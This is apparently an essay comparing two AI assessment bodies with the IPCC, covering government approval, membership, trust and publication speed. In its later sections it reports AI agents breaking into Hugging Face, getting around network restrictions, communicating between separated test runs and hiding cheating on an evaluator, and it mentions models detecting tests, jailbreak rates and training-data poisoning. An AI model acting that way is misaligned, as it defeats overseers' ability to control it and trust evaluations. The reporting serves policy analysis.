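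The institutes have weak legitimacy, as the 2024 comparison predicted. Each answers to its own government, and Kenya is the only member of their network from a poorer country. The UN panel includes the network among several forums it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Weak legitimacy is a smaller problem for a laboratory than for an assessment. People can accept a test result from an institute they had no say in, as long as somebody they trust has examined it. This is probably the best argument for having separate bodies produce evidence and review it.

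The separation is incomplete in practice because Britain's AISI tests models, coordinates the network and supplies most of the safety report's secretariat. A reader who distrusts the British government could therefore doubt both the evidence and the review of it. The UN panel is an alternative for such a reader, since its secretariat is separate and its members come from far more countries.

The "strong" rating for robustness is the 2024 score that now looks least accurate. Pouget and colleagues reasoned that a small group of friendly countries doing technical work was unlikely to have dramatic disagreements. Since then, the American government has changed its policy on AI safety, and its institute has had three names. The prediction was not entirely wrong, since the network kept all ten members, but the network dropped the word "safety" from its name.

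### Two reports, one body of evidence

A second report corroborates the first only if its authors reached their conclusion independently. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report both for the evidence dilemma and for the point that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. It also lists that report twice in its references, under different numbers. A minister who found the dilemma in both reports and took this as independent confirmation would be counting one source twice.

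Elsewhere the panel did its own reading. Both reports warn that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and the panel cites a separate study of this. But two teams reading the same research can still repeat its mistakes. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. The safety report also uses the length of programming tasks to describe progress. If that measure turned out to be misleading, both reports would be wrong in the same direction.

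The second report can still persuade people whom the first would not, such as officials who distrust a document produced with British staff. The finding gains legitimacy but no new evidence, which is roughly what Pouget and colleagues hoped for when the UN used the narrow report. Bengio's two roles probably make this easier, but they also leave someone who thinks he exaggerates the dangers of AI without a view formed independently of him in either report. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing some experts and staff, which is a much looser connection than sharing a chair.

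Duplication creates extra work for experts and governments. Both groups review capabilities, cyberattacks, biological risks, control and jobs, and they draw on a limited supply of experts who also have research to do. A small ministry has two long reports to read. But a second team may catch an error the first missed. Neither report is guaranteed to continue, and if one ended, governments would still have the other.

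The worry that governments will pick whichever report they like has not yet been properly tested. The United States declined to support one report and voted against the other, so it did not choose between them. The reports also have not disagreed about anything important. The safety report said that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and five months later the panel wrote that over a billion used conversational AI. Growth and different definitions could easily explain the difference.

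Governments would be more tempted to exploit a similar gap in estimates of job losses. Under the 2024 plan, a government that had approved the UN's text would have found it awkward to quote the narrow report against it. No government has approved either existing text, so each government can quote whichever figure suits it. The two teams could make this selective quoting harder by publishing a short note whenever their findings differ, saying whether the cause is new data, a different definition or a real disagreement. Because Bengio leads both groups, the note should be easy to arrange, although his critics would reasonably want somebody else to write it.

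## What government approval and wider membership do to findings and trust

No government has approved either AI report, so the evidence on what approval does to scientific findings comes mostly from the IPCC. Critics claim that governments weaken what scientists write. Researchers have studied this claim in some detail, and their work suggests that governments keep most findings but can remove those that affect a negotiation. Supporters of broad panels claim that people trust an assessment more when its members come from many countries, but there is much less evidence for this.

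### Who tries to change the text

*The Politics of Approval* draws on interviews, observation of IPCC sessions and the meeting records of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. About 100 governments attend a typical approval session, but only around 30 take an active part. When governments approved the three main summaries of the sixth assessment in 2021 and 2022, the EU and its member countries made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

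Some of these governments wanted softer wording. Saudi Arabia has questioned the certainty of IPCC findings since the first assessment in 1990. While governments were approving the latest summary on mitigation (ways to limit climate change), Saudi Arabia asked seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions, which would have limited those sentences to fossil fuels burned without capturing the carbon.

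Government requests to weaken findings often fail. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia wanted to qualify a statement that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept the phrase. At a later session that year, objections from the same two countries reportedly lowered the stated certainty of another finding, and an author is said to have walked out. In Madrid in 1995, the leading Saudi delegate told the climate scientist Ben Santer that an author's job was to serve governments and not to have an independent opinion. Saudi Arabia then withdrew its objection to Santer's sentence because a footnote would have named it as the only country opposed.

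Intervention counts show which governments were active but not what they argued for. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions in the sixth assessment, often to support the authors or stress urgency.

The rules still favour governments that want to say less. A government that wants a stronger sentence needs the authors and every other government to agree, but to get a sentence removed it may only have to keep objecting until time runs out. Chris Field, who co-chaired the 2014 report on the impacts of climate change, said in Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. He thought this helped explain why IPCC findings sound so measured. In 2023 Finland tried to have a summary name fossil fuels as the root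 cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

### Drafts compared with approved summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final text of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. This is consistent with Field, because delegates can ask for more explanation or examples, which the authors can supply from the chapters.

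For the 2014 summary on impacts, the team also classified all 886 revisions by purpose. The authors had made 598 of them before the session, in response to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came from the session. The earlier revisions mostly made the text clearer or more rigorous. Those from the session more often added examples, made a point more relevant to policy, or shifted the emphasis. Changes in how heavily a statement was qualified, the category closest to softening, made up only about 6% of the purposes recorded for the session, and some of those changes may have removed a qualification.

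The team also counted the words in passages that were politically sensitive in the fifth assessment:

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | Physical science | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming | Physical science | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts | 113 | 259 |
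| Box on the UN climate convention's objective | Impacts | 445 | 593 |
| Box on the same objective | Synthesis | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation | 677 | 233 |

Sensitive passages usually got longer, but they shrank or disappeared when governments could not agree. The outcome can depend heavily on the session. There were two boxes on the convention's objective, which is to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and delegates approved a longer version of one after extensive discussion and deleted the other.

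The passage on cumulative emissions shows that authors can get a finding approved despite government opposition. It introduced governments to the carbon budget, the idea that the total carbon dioxide people emit largely determines how far the planet warms. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The authors had expected resistance because of review comments and rumours, so they had prepared the underlying chapter with particular care.

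Word counts don't show whether changes make a summary more useful. The extra 85 words on observed warming could explain the finding or obscure it with qualifications. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by 27% but lost some of its most important figures. Its 2022 successor grew from 31 pages to 53, and *The Politics of Approval* suggests that some governments may have wanted a longer text because it would be harder to use. The authors also wrote the original draft with governments in mind, so the comparison would miss any finding they had already left out to avoid a fight, as De Pryck reports that some do.

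Field was also one of the study's four authors, so he was helping to judge revisions to a report he had co-chaired. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The team's inside knowledge helped it understand why people had made each change, but the result would be more convincing if coders with no stake in the report had also reached it.

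### The figures removed in Berlin

The clearest case of governments removing a finding occurred in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the summary on mitigation. The draft contained graphs of how emissions had changed in countries grouped by income or region. Rich countries had contributed most to warming since the industrial revolution, but their emissions had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries, such as China, were rising quickly.

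Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the graphs were directly relevant to who should cut emissions. Developed countries mostly wanted to classify countries by income and to emphasise present and future emissions. Several developing countries with growing emissions wanted to keep the older division, under which only developed countries had binding targets. In written comments, China asked for more on historical emissions and emissions per person. Another comment, which reflects the position of developed countries, included the objection that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions since 1850.

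A contact group met over three days and failed to agree, so delegates deleted the disputed material. Mach and colleagues count three lost figures and ten lost panels, while *The Politics of Approval* counts four lost figures. Delegates also cut the section on international cooperation by about two-thirds. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write it, put the loss at almost 75%, according to National Geographic (2014). According to Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*, developing countries led the opposition to the graphs, but rich countries objected to other passages.

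Stavins complained that governments had insisted on changes for "purely political" reasons and had treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock 2014) describes three commentaries that report authors published in *Science* in July. David Victor and colleagues argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust after years of work and review. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the report, replied that the authors had kept the summary consistent with the underlying chapters and that it remained scientifically credible. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues wanted to keep government approval because it distinguishes the IPCC from "any number of technical reports".

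Edenhofer's defence holds for the sentences that stayed in the summary. The deleted material remained in the full report and its technical summary, and some of the authors published the deleted figures in *Science*. But a minister who read only the approved summary would not have learned which group of countries was driving the recent growth in emissions. Governments removed that information because it was one of the most useful things to know before the Paris negotiations. Dubash is right that an unapproved report would have had less standing in the negotiations, but approval gave no standing to the figures that governments removed.

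*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) helps to explain such outcomes. De Pryck studied the approval of the synthesis report later in 2014 and found that governments and authors agree on the document as a whole, with each side trying to get its views included somewhere. The resulting document tends to present climate change as a problem without politics. A graph that shows whose emissions are rising is harder to fit into such a document than a statement that the planet is warming.

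Judging governments' past policies may be just as difficult. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that officials will grudgingly accept a warning that their plans are too weak, but that a body whose reports governments approve will struggle to assess which policies have failed. Its evidence is past episodes, not measurements. It also argues that the IPCC has found it just as hard to criticise its own work, a difficulty for which governments are not entirely to blame.

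### Scientists' own caution

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed several comparisons of IPCC projections with what later happened in *Climate change prediction*, and concluded that scientists had understated the effects of warming more often than exaggerated them. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, yet no IPCC projection at that point had allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing could release.

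Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists value restraint, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than before accepting a mild one. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". The IPCC's projections come from chapters that scientists write and governments do not edit line by line. If Brysse and colleagues are right, some of the caution that critics blame on government delegates was there before the approval session began.

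The pattern has exceptions. The first IPCC assessment projected more warming than occurred, and the IPCC was slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a later group of specialists. Some of the comparisons relied on the same data, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons cover only a small share of all climate projections. Other scientists reject the broader charge of underestimation. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg points out that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

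The cause of this pattern is also harder to establish than the pattern itself. Projections of sea level were low partly because they underestimated how much ice Greenland and Antarctica would lose. Scientists could have made that mistake because they did not yet understand ice sheets well, rather than because they were timid. Governments can also contribute to a chapter's caution indirectly, since authors who expect a difficult approval may write more cautiously from the start.

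### Disputes over when findings appear

Governments can also keep findings out of a negotiation by delaying their publication. The dispute over the seventh assessment's schedule has lasted through six consecutive IPCC sessions, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the 2028 review of the Paris Agreement.

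In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the options for the IPCC's report timetable to four schedules (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Two would deliver the last report by October 2028, and the others in February or July 2029. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, then suspended the meeting. When it resumed online, governments agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the schedule until March (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*). Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026 (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*), so the two faster schedules look unlikely.

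Supporters of a slower schedule have a case. Bomzan, writing for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so the fast schedules would leave them less than three years. She also says that fitting the science to a political deadline politicises it. But with a slower schedule, whatever its supporters' motives, negotiators in 2028 would probably have no new approved assessment of how to cut emissions. A delay of a few months could affect them as much as the deletions in Berlin, and nobody could detect that effect by comparing drafts.

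There is also some evidence that governments are bargaining harder over wording. Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists attended the Hangzhou session in February 2025 and reported in *Delays and Disagreements* that delegates had weakened scientific language. She is one observer, and her organisation campaigns for climate action. The main summaries of the seventh assessment have not yet gone to governments for approval, so it is too early to know whether governments will cut more from them than from earlier ones.

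### Who shapes a report once its authors are in place

The case for wide membership assumes that people from more countries will influence a report's content. In the IPCC, fewer countries have influence as the work gets closer to the summary. American and British scientists filled 10 of the 22 posts leading chapters of the 2007 report on physical science, 37 of the 106 lead author posts, and 7 of the 24 review editor posts. Across the fifth and sixth assessments, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted summaries, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%. The pattern is changing slowly, as Brazil, India and South Africa have become important contributors.

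Part of the reason is that the scientists who lead a report want drafters who can summarise well and defend the text in front of delegates, usually in English. Governments can also help their scientists find the time and money. All but one of the 14 countries had someone in the IPCC's elected leadership during one of the two assessments.

The countries that supply the most authors also tend to comment most. Ten governments supplied most of the comments on an early draft of the IPCC's 2007 physical science summary, and nine of them had also supplied 78% of its authors. An IPCC survey found that about 32% of the developing countries and former communist economies that replied had not organised any government review of the third or fourth assessment, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Only 19 countries in the first group replied, and the true figure is probably higher. At approval sessions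 for the synthesis reports, 104 of the 177 countries that have ever attended were represented by a single delegate.

*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines government comments on the latest IPCC mitigation summary and argues that shared nationality creates ties between authors and governments that can bias a report. If so, adding an author from a country may give that country's government, as well as its researchers, a say in the report. Governments have less opportunity for this kind of influence at the UN panel, where they have no right to comment on drafts, than at the International AI Safety Report, where they comment through their nominees.

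Approval sessions can partly make up for narrow authorship. In the 1990s, an IPCC report on the economics of climate change included estimates that put a higher monetary value on a life in a rich country than on one in a poor country. Developing countries refused to accept this, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session. Caribbean states later pressed for a review of the 2°C limit because they thought that much warming threatened their survival. Their campaign contributed to the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, a limit that few scientists had studied before the Paris Agreement. In both cases, governments raised an issue that existing research and its authors had given little weight.

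Excluding governments from the drafting of an AI assessment prevents them from deleting findings, but it also removes the stage at which poorer countries have most effectively challenged IPCC authors. The assessment would need authors who can raise those objections themselves and who have real influence over the summary as well as a place on the list of contributors.

### Does wide membership bring trust?

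Bert Bolin's view that developing countries distrust assessments made without them deserves weight because, as the IPCC's first chairman, he had to persuade these governments himself. More recent evidence also comes largely from insiders. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) draws on interviews with nine IPCC contributors about the source of the organisation's authority. It concludes that the IPCC's agreement with governments on the state of knowledge was arguably a greater achievement than its reports. But six of the nine interviewees worked in Europe, and most were senior men from the global North. They could describe how scientists see the IPCC better than how officials or newspaper readers in developing countries see it.

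The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 gives reason to doubt that wider membership earns trust, because its wide authorship did not win over governments that had never agreed to the exercise. Choosing two Americans for the UN panel did not win over the United States either. Membership may still have mattered in both cases, since the opposition could have been stronger without it. But the authors' nationalities were clearly not enough where a government objected to the process or the organisation behind it.

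The researchers in these studies watched sessions, interviewed participants, and counted authors, words and interventions. None of them ran an experiment that showed officials in different countries the same finding while varying who had written or approved it. Without that kind of test, it is hard to separate the effect of membership on trust from the effects of a report's content, its sponsor, and the reader's politics. That wide membership increases trust is a reasonable hypothesis, and experienced people support it, but these studies do not measure how large the effect is or whom it affects.

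The two AI reports would make a useful comparison, because the UN panel's members have 37 nationalities while almost all the safety report's writers worked in North America or Europe. The counts are not quite equivalent, because the UN records nationality and a list of writers usually shows where they work. The panel members' nationalities also do not show who drafted the summary or settled disagreements, the stages at which a few countries have dominated the IPCC.

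### How the IPCC recovered from the glacier error

The projection that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 damaged trust in the IPCC more than any other sentence it has published. It appeared in a chapter of the 2007 report on impacts and came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview instead of published research. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, when it was already under attack over leaked emails between climate scientists.

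Neither wide membership nor government approval had caught the error. The sentence was not in the summary, so delegates never examined it line by line, and governments had accepted the chapter as part of a report of nearly a thousand pages. Ordinary scientific review should have caught it. Reviewers had questioned the claim before publication, but the authors did not deal with their comments properly.

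In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended that review editors make sure authors respond to important comments, and that authors follow clearer rules on sources that have not been peer reviewed. It also recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, more consistent language about uncertainty, and a small executive committee that could respond quickly between sessions. In answering the council's questionnaire, one senior IPCC figure complained that a single person had chaired the final stretch of an approval session for more than 24 hours.

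The IPCC adopted many of these changes, including a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* adds that the IPCC set up a task force to restore its credibility. Governments kept relying on its work, and many people credit the fifth assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. This suggests that the IPCC regained credibility with governments, the audience that mattered most to it.

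The reforms probably helped, but they were not the only cause. The error was in one regional projection and did not affect the main findings. Evidence of human-caused warming also kept accumulating, which Bremer and Wagner think left less room for denial by the time of the fifth assessment. Committed sceptics continued to distrust the IPCC whatever it did. The reforms gave everyone else a reason to think similar mistakes were less likely, and a way to correct any that occurred.

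An AI assessment should set up a correction procedure before it needs one. The UN panel's first report had no published outside review and relied partly on company material that had not been peer reviewed. A wrong number in it might come from a developer's blog post, much as the glacier date came from a campaign group. Having panel members from many countries would not have made anyone check the source.

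### What would settle the question for AI

Judging by the IPCC's record, governments approving a report would probably not remove a general finding that some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Delegates might make it longer and ask for examples. They would be much more likely to fight over findings that compare countries. A graph of the UN panel's figures on how unevenly computing power is distributed among countries would resemble the emissions graphs that governments deleted in Berlin, particularly if governments were negotiating limits on computing power at the time. An evaluation of whether a country's AI law had worked would face a similar risk.

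Keeping governments out would not guarantee bold findings if AI scientists share the caution that Brysse and colleagues describe among climate scientists. But they may not, because climate scientists faced constant accusations of alarmism, while some prominent AI researchers have built their public reputations partly on warnings. Ireland's nominee found the interim safety report too negative, whereas Brysse and colleagues were concerned about understatement. Researchers can test this by later checking whether the safety report's scenarios for 2030 were too dramatic or not dramatic enough.

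To test whether approval weakens findings, researchers could take several draft summaries on AI and have the authors revise each in two ways. One version would respond only to comments from outside experts, and the other would also go through a session in which current or former diplomats had to approve every line. Specialists who did not know which version they were reading would then compare each with the underlying chapter, rate how accurately and how strongly it stated the findings, and note what it left out. If the approved versions lost more, especially where the findings compared countries, the critics would have strong evidence that approval weakens findings. Diplomats have less at stake in an exercise than in a real negotiation, so researchers should also apply the same blind ratings to the IPCC's existing drafts and approved summaries.

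Testing the claim about trust requires an experiment on readers. Researchers could send officials in many countries the same two-page summary of a finding and randomly vary the description of how it was produced. Some would read that the authors came mostly from North America and Europe, others that they came from every region, and others that one came from the reader's own country. Half of each group would also read that governments had approved the text. The officials would then rate how sound and fair they considered the summary, and researchers could record whether they passed it to a colleague or asked for the full report. The test should include both findings that a government would welcome and findings that it would not, because people usually trust good news without persuasion.

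Bolin had in mind years of taking part, which may have more effect than a one-line description of the authors. Researchers could therefore also interview the same officials before and after a scientist from their country joins the UN panel, and compare their answers with those of officials from countries without a member. The panel's first members serve until February 2029, which leaves time to prepare the interviews before the next appointments.

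## Can an assessment keep pace with AI and still be checked?

The UN panel's authors have little time, because the AI systems they describe change within months. Sarkki and colleagues found that biodiversity assessments had to trade quality against speed, and the same tradeoff is sharper in AI. Authors can save time by citing research before it has been peer reviewed, publishing short updates, or using software for some of the reading. All of these affect the chance that someone will catch a mistake before a minister reads the assessment.

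### How far AI moves between reports

An IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, though the sixth ran from 2015 to 2023. An IPBES assessment takes about three years. The two AI reports work on a cycle of about a year. The full editions of the International AI Safety Report came out thirteen months apart, and the UN panel has to report annually. In July 2026 the United Nations described the panel as "designed to move with the technology".

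A climate assessment can stay useful for six years partly because the planet warms by only two or three tenths of a degree per decade. A common measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that gives AI agents software and research tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The report's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since.

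To find the number of doublings between two reports, divide the months between them by the doubling time. A year contains 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7, doublings at the slow rate and 12 ÷ 4, or 3, at the fast rate. After *n* doublings, the task length has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ. Suppose that the best agents could complete a one-hour task when the authors of a report finished reading:

| Time until the next report | Doublings | Task length by then |
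|---|---|---|
| 1 year (AI reports) | 1.7 to 3 | 3.3 to 8 hours |
| 3 years (IPBES) | 5 to 9 | 35 to 512 hours |
| 6 years (IPCC) | 10 to 18 | about 1,250 to 262,000 hours |

After a year, the agents could do between half a day's and a full day's work. A reader who knew the trend could roughly correct for that. After six years, the slow rate gives about seven months of full-time work and the fast rate about 130 years. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the trend could slow or stop long before then. But the two figures differ by a factor of about 210, so readers of a six-year-old report could not estimate how out of date it was.

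A report's evidence is also older than the report. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 for the February 2026 edition, so the newest evidence was about two months old on publication and a year old by December 2026.

### What the doubling time leaves out

METR's headline figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. That success rate is too low for work such as handling a bank's payments. Bengio and colleagues reported a shorter length for tasks that agents could do reliably. Agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, close to the slow rate in the table.

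The measure covers software and research tasks, so it is a poor guide to how well a system translates medical advice or handles physical objects. It also doesn't measure effects on society, and a doubling in the length of tasks that agents can complete doesn't mean that twice as many people will lose their jobs. The UN panel reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. Both countries had access to much the same models.

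### Findings that lasted and findings that did not

Of the findings in the first two editions of the safety report, those about capabilities went out of date fastest. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the half-hour figure from February was far too low. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was 19% in January 2025, when the first edition came out. The UN panel's July 2026 report put it at 88%.

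The explanation for progress changed too. Until early 2025, most improvement came from building larger models and training them on more data. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that improvement increasingly came from refining models after their initial training and using more computing power when they generate answers.

The findings on jobs held up better. The first edition, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, warned that the effect on jobs would "likely be profound", though it noted that many economists thought new jobs could make up for the losses. A year later economists still disagreed. The second edition added early evidence that overall employment had not changed, although demand for early-career workers had weakened in some occupations, such as writing. The original warning survived partly because it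 didn't say when the "profound" effect would occur, which made it compatible with almost anything that could have happened in thirteen months.

Loss of control is harder to judge. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The February statement was arguably still true, because it defined loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop these agents. In September, the UN Scientific Panel on AI used a broader definition, which requires only that humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system. The two definitions may confuse anyone who compares the documents.

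An official reassured by the February statement would still have been surprised that summer. But the same edition warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in their evaluations, and OpenAI's agents did cheat an evaluator. The warning about how things could go wrong stayed accurate longer than the description of what systems could do at the time. Authors could help readers by dating each description of capabilities and naming the result that would overturn it.

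### Preprints and Key Updates

METR posted its work on task length online as a preprint, before peer review, on 19 March 2025. The UN panel cites the peer-reviewed conference version with a 2026 date. Assessment authors who waited for that version would have lost at least nine months, or roughly one to two doublings in task length. They would still have needed a newer source for the faster recent rate, which the panel took from the website of Epoch AI, a research group.

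Assessment authors who cite a preprint take on the checking that a journal's reviewers would have done. They may do it well, but they have little time, and some papers will be outside their expertise. The safety report's outside reviewers can catch what they miss. But the UN panel described no outside review of its first report, so a preprint could have reached a minister after only its own authors and the panel had examined it.

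The safety report's team also tried publishing more often. It introduced Key Updates because the field was changing too quickly for one report a year, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025). The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October 2025, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The second update reported that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could compromise a model. It also found that models anyone can download were less than a year behind the leading ones.

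A regulator drafting security rules that winter could use those figures more than two months before the full edition appeared. The first update came nearly four months ahead, long enough for one doubling at the fast rate. It is less clear how much checking was lost by publishing the updates early. The press release mentions more than 100 experts and the backing of over 30 countries, but it attributes both to the report as a whole and does not state who reviewed the update. However, the full edition covered the same subjects soon afterwards, so its reviewers had a chance to correct any errors.

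### The UN panel's thematic briefs

The UN panel has published two thematic briefs between its annual reports. Neither covers any of the planned subjects that the panel gave as examples in July.

The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026 and examined the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide their cheating. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel relied on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control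 was or when one might happen.

Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) explained that the panel released this brief unedited, in time for the General Assembly, because it was meant for national leaders. Two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. In UN usage, "unedited" means that UN editors have not finished with a text, not that it hasn't had scientific review. The panel said in its press release that its findings were not subject to UN review or approval, and neither the release nor the brief's web page mentions outside reviewers. The panel promised to post revised versions and keep the earlier ones available, so later readers will be able to see any corrections, but leaders who read only the September version will not.

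Tucker, Dignum and Ericson published their objections fifteen days later in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). They argued that the panel had treated poor security and oversight at a company as a technical problem with a model, and had read too much into the agents' written messages. For example, the panel wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues argued that such messages reflect only what text is plausible given the training data and the situation, and are not evidence of a motive.

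The first objection goes too far. The panel had named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and it attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The objection about motives is stronger, because scientists have not settled how far a model's written reasoning reveals why it acts. The panel had written in July that ensuring such reasoning was faithful was essential. An outside reviewer would probably have asked for more careful wording. The panel could have sent its draft to a few critics at the start of September and had their comments in time for the leaders' meeting, though METR had published its investigation only in August.

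The second brief, published on 20 November, was for governments deciding how to build their own AI capacity. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from a network of UN staff, the brief's main finding is that countries can benefit from AI in several ways and need not develop the most advanced models. Systems designed for specific tasks have already helped in health and agriculture. Countries can work with native speakers to test whether a system performs well and safely in their languages. The panel also gave examples of national training programmes and shared computing.

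These findings will date slowly. Advice to involve native speakers in testing would have been just as useful the following spring, and no event required the panel to publish in November. The UNIN summary does not mention outside review. If there was none, the panel had less excuse for skipping it in November than in September.

### How much evidence should policy wait for?

Faster publication helps when evidence already exists but nobody has brought it together. It can't produce ten years of employment data or reveal what companies have not published. Policymakers therefore still face the evidence dilemma, which the two AI reports describe differently. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments can go wrong by acting too early or by waiting too long. The UN panel's summary mentions only the second danger, that it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists.

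The difference matters because the two versions suggest different advice. At the July launch, Bengio said that AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (Le Poidevin, Reuters). Guterres told governments not to wait and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The advice not to wait follows easily from the panel's version, but under the safety report's version, a government would first have to ask how much damage a mistaken rule could do.

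The threshold for training computation in President Biden's 2023 executive order shows how quickly an early rule can become outdated. Within little more than two years, developers were getting more of their improvements from the computing power models use while answering, which a training threshold does not count. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the threshold never became entrenched. A similar figure in a treaty could have been much harder to change.

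But waiting would not have produced a perfect threshold either, and governments can act on some problems without settling the scientific dispute. Tucker and colleagues argue that legal liability for corporate misconduct is already sufficient grounds for action, whatever one believes about catastrophic risk. The panel had already written in its first brief that courts would have difficulty establishing causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one company to cover. Liability is probably a good answer to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim and the responsible company are known. It is weaker against a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's assets.

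How much evidence a government needs should depend on the measure it is considering. A requirement to report serious incidents is fairly cheap, easy to repeal, and produces evidence for the next decision. The panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A ban on a whole class of models would need much stronger evidence, because it could deprive people of benefits. Assessors cannot choose between these measures without recommending policy, but they can state how confident they are in each finding and what new evidence would change their minds.

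### Using AI to review research

Authors could also save time by letting AI do some of the reading. *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2025), which draws on interviews with 18 people who worked on IPCC assessments, reports that the sixth assessment covered more than 66,000 articles and that its three main reports ran to over 8,000 pages. The IPCC's experts volunteer their time, and interviewees commonly complained that they got little professional recognition for it.

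The UN panel reports that AI has cut the work of screening papers for relevance by roughly 60% in some settings. If screening took a team ten weeks, this would save six. It would not shorten the roughly four months that the IPCC allows for its two rounds of review, or help governments agree on a schedule. The UN panel wrote its first report in about four months, so six weeks would be a large saving, and its members could use the time for outside review.

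*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using AI to find research, to draft the synthesis, and to explain the finished report to readers. It argues that drafting by AI could damage what makes the IPCC valuable. The IPCC's authority comes partly from hundreds of scientists, and later governments, working through their disagreements until they share an account of the evidence. An AI draft might be accurate without any of them having changed their minds.

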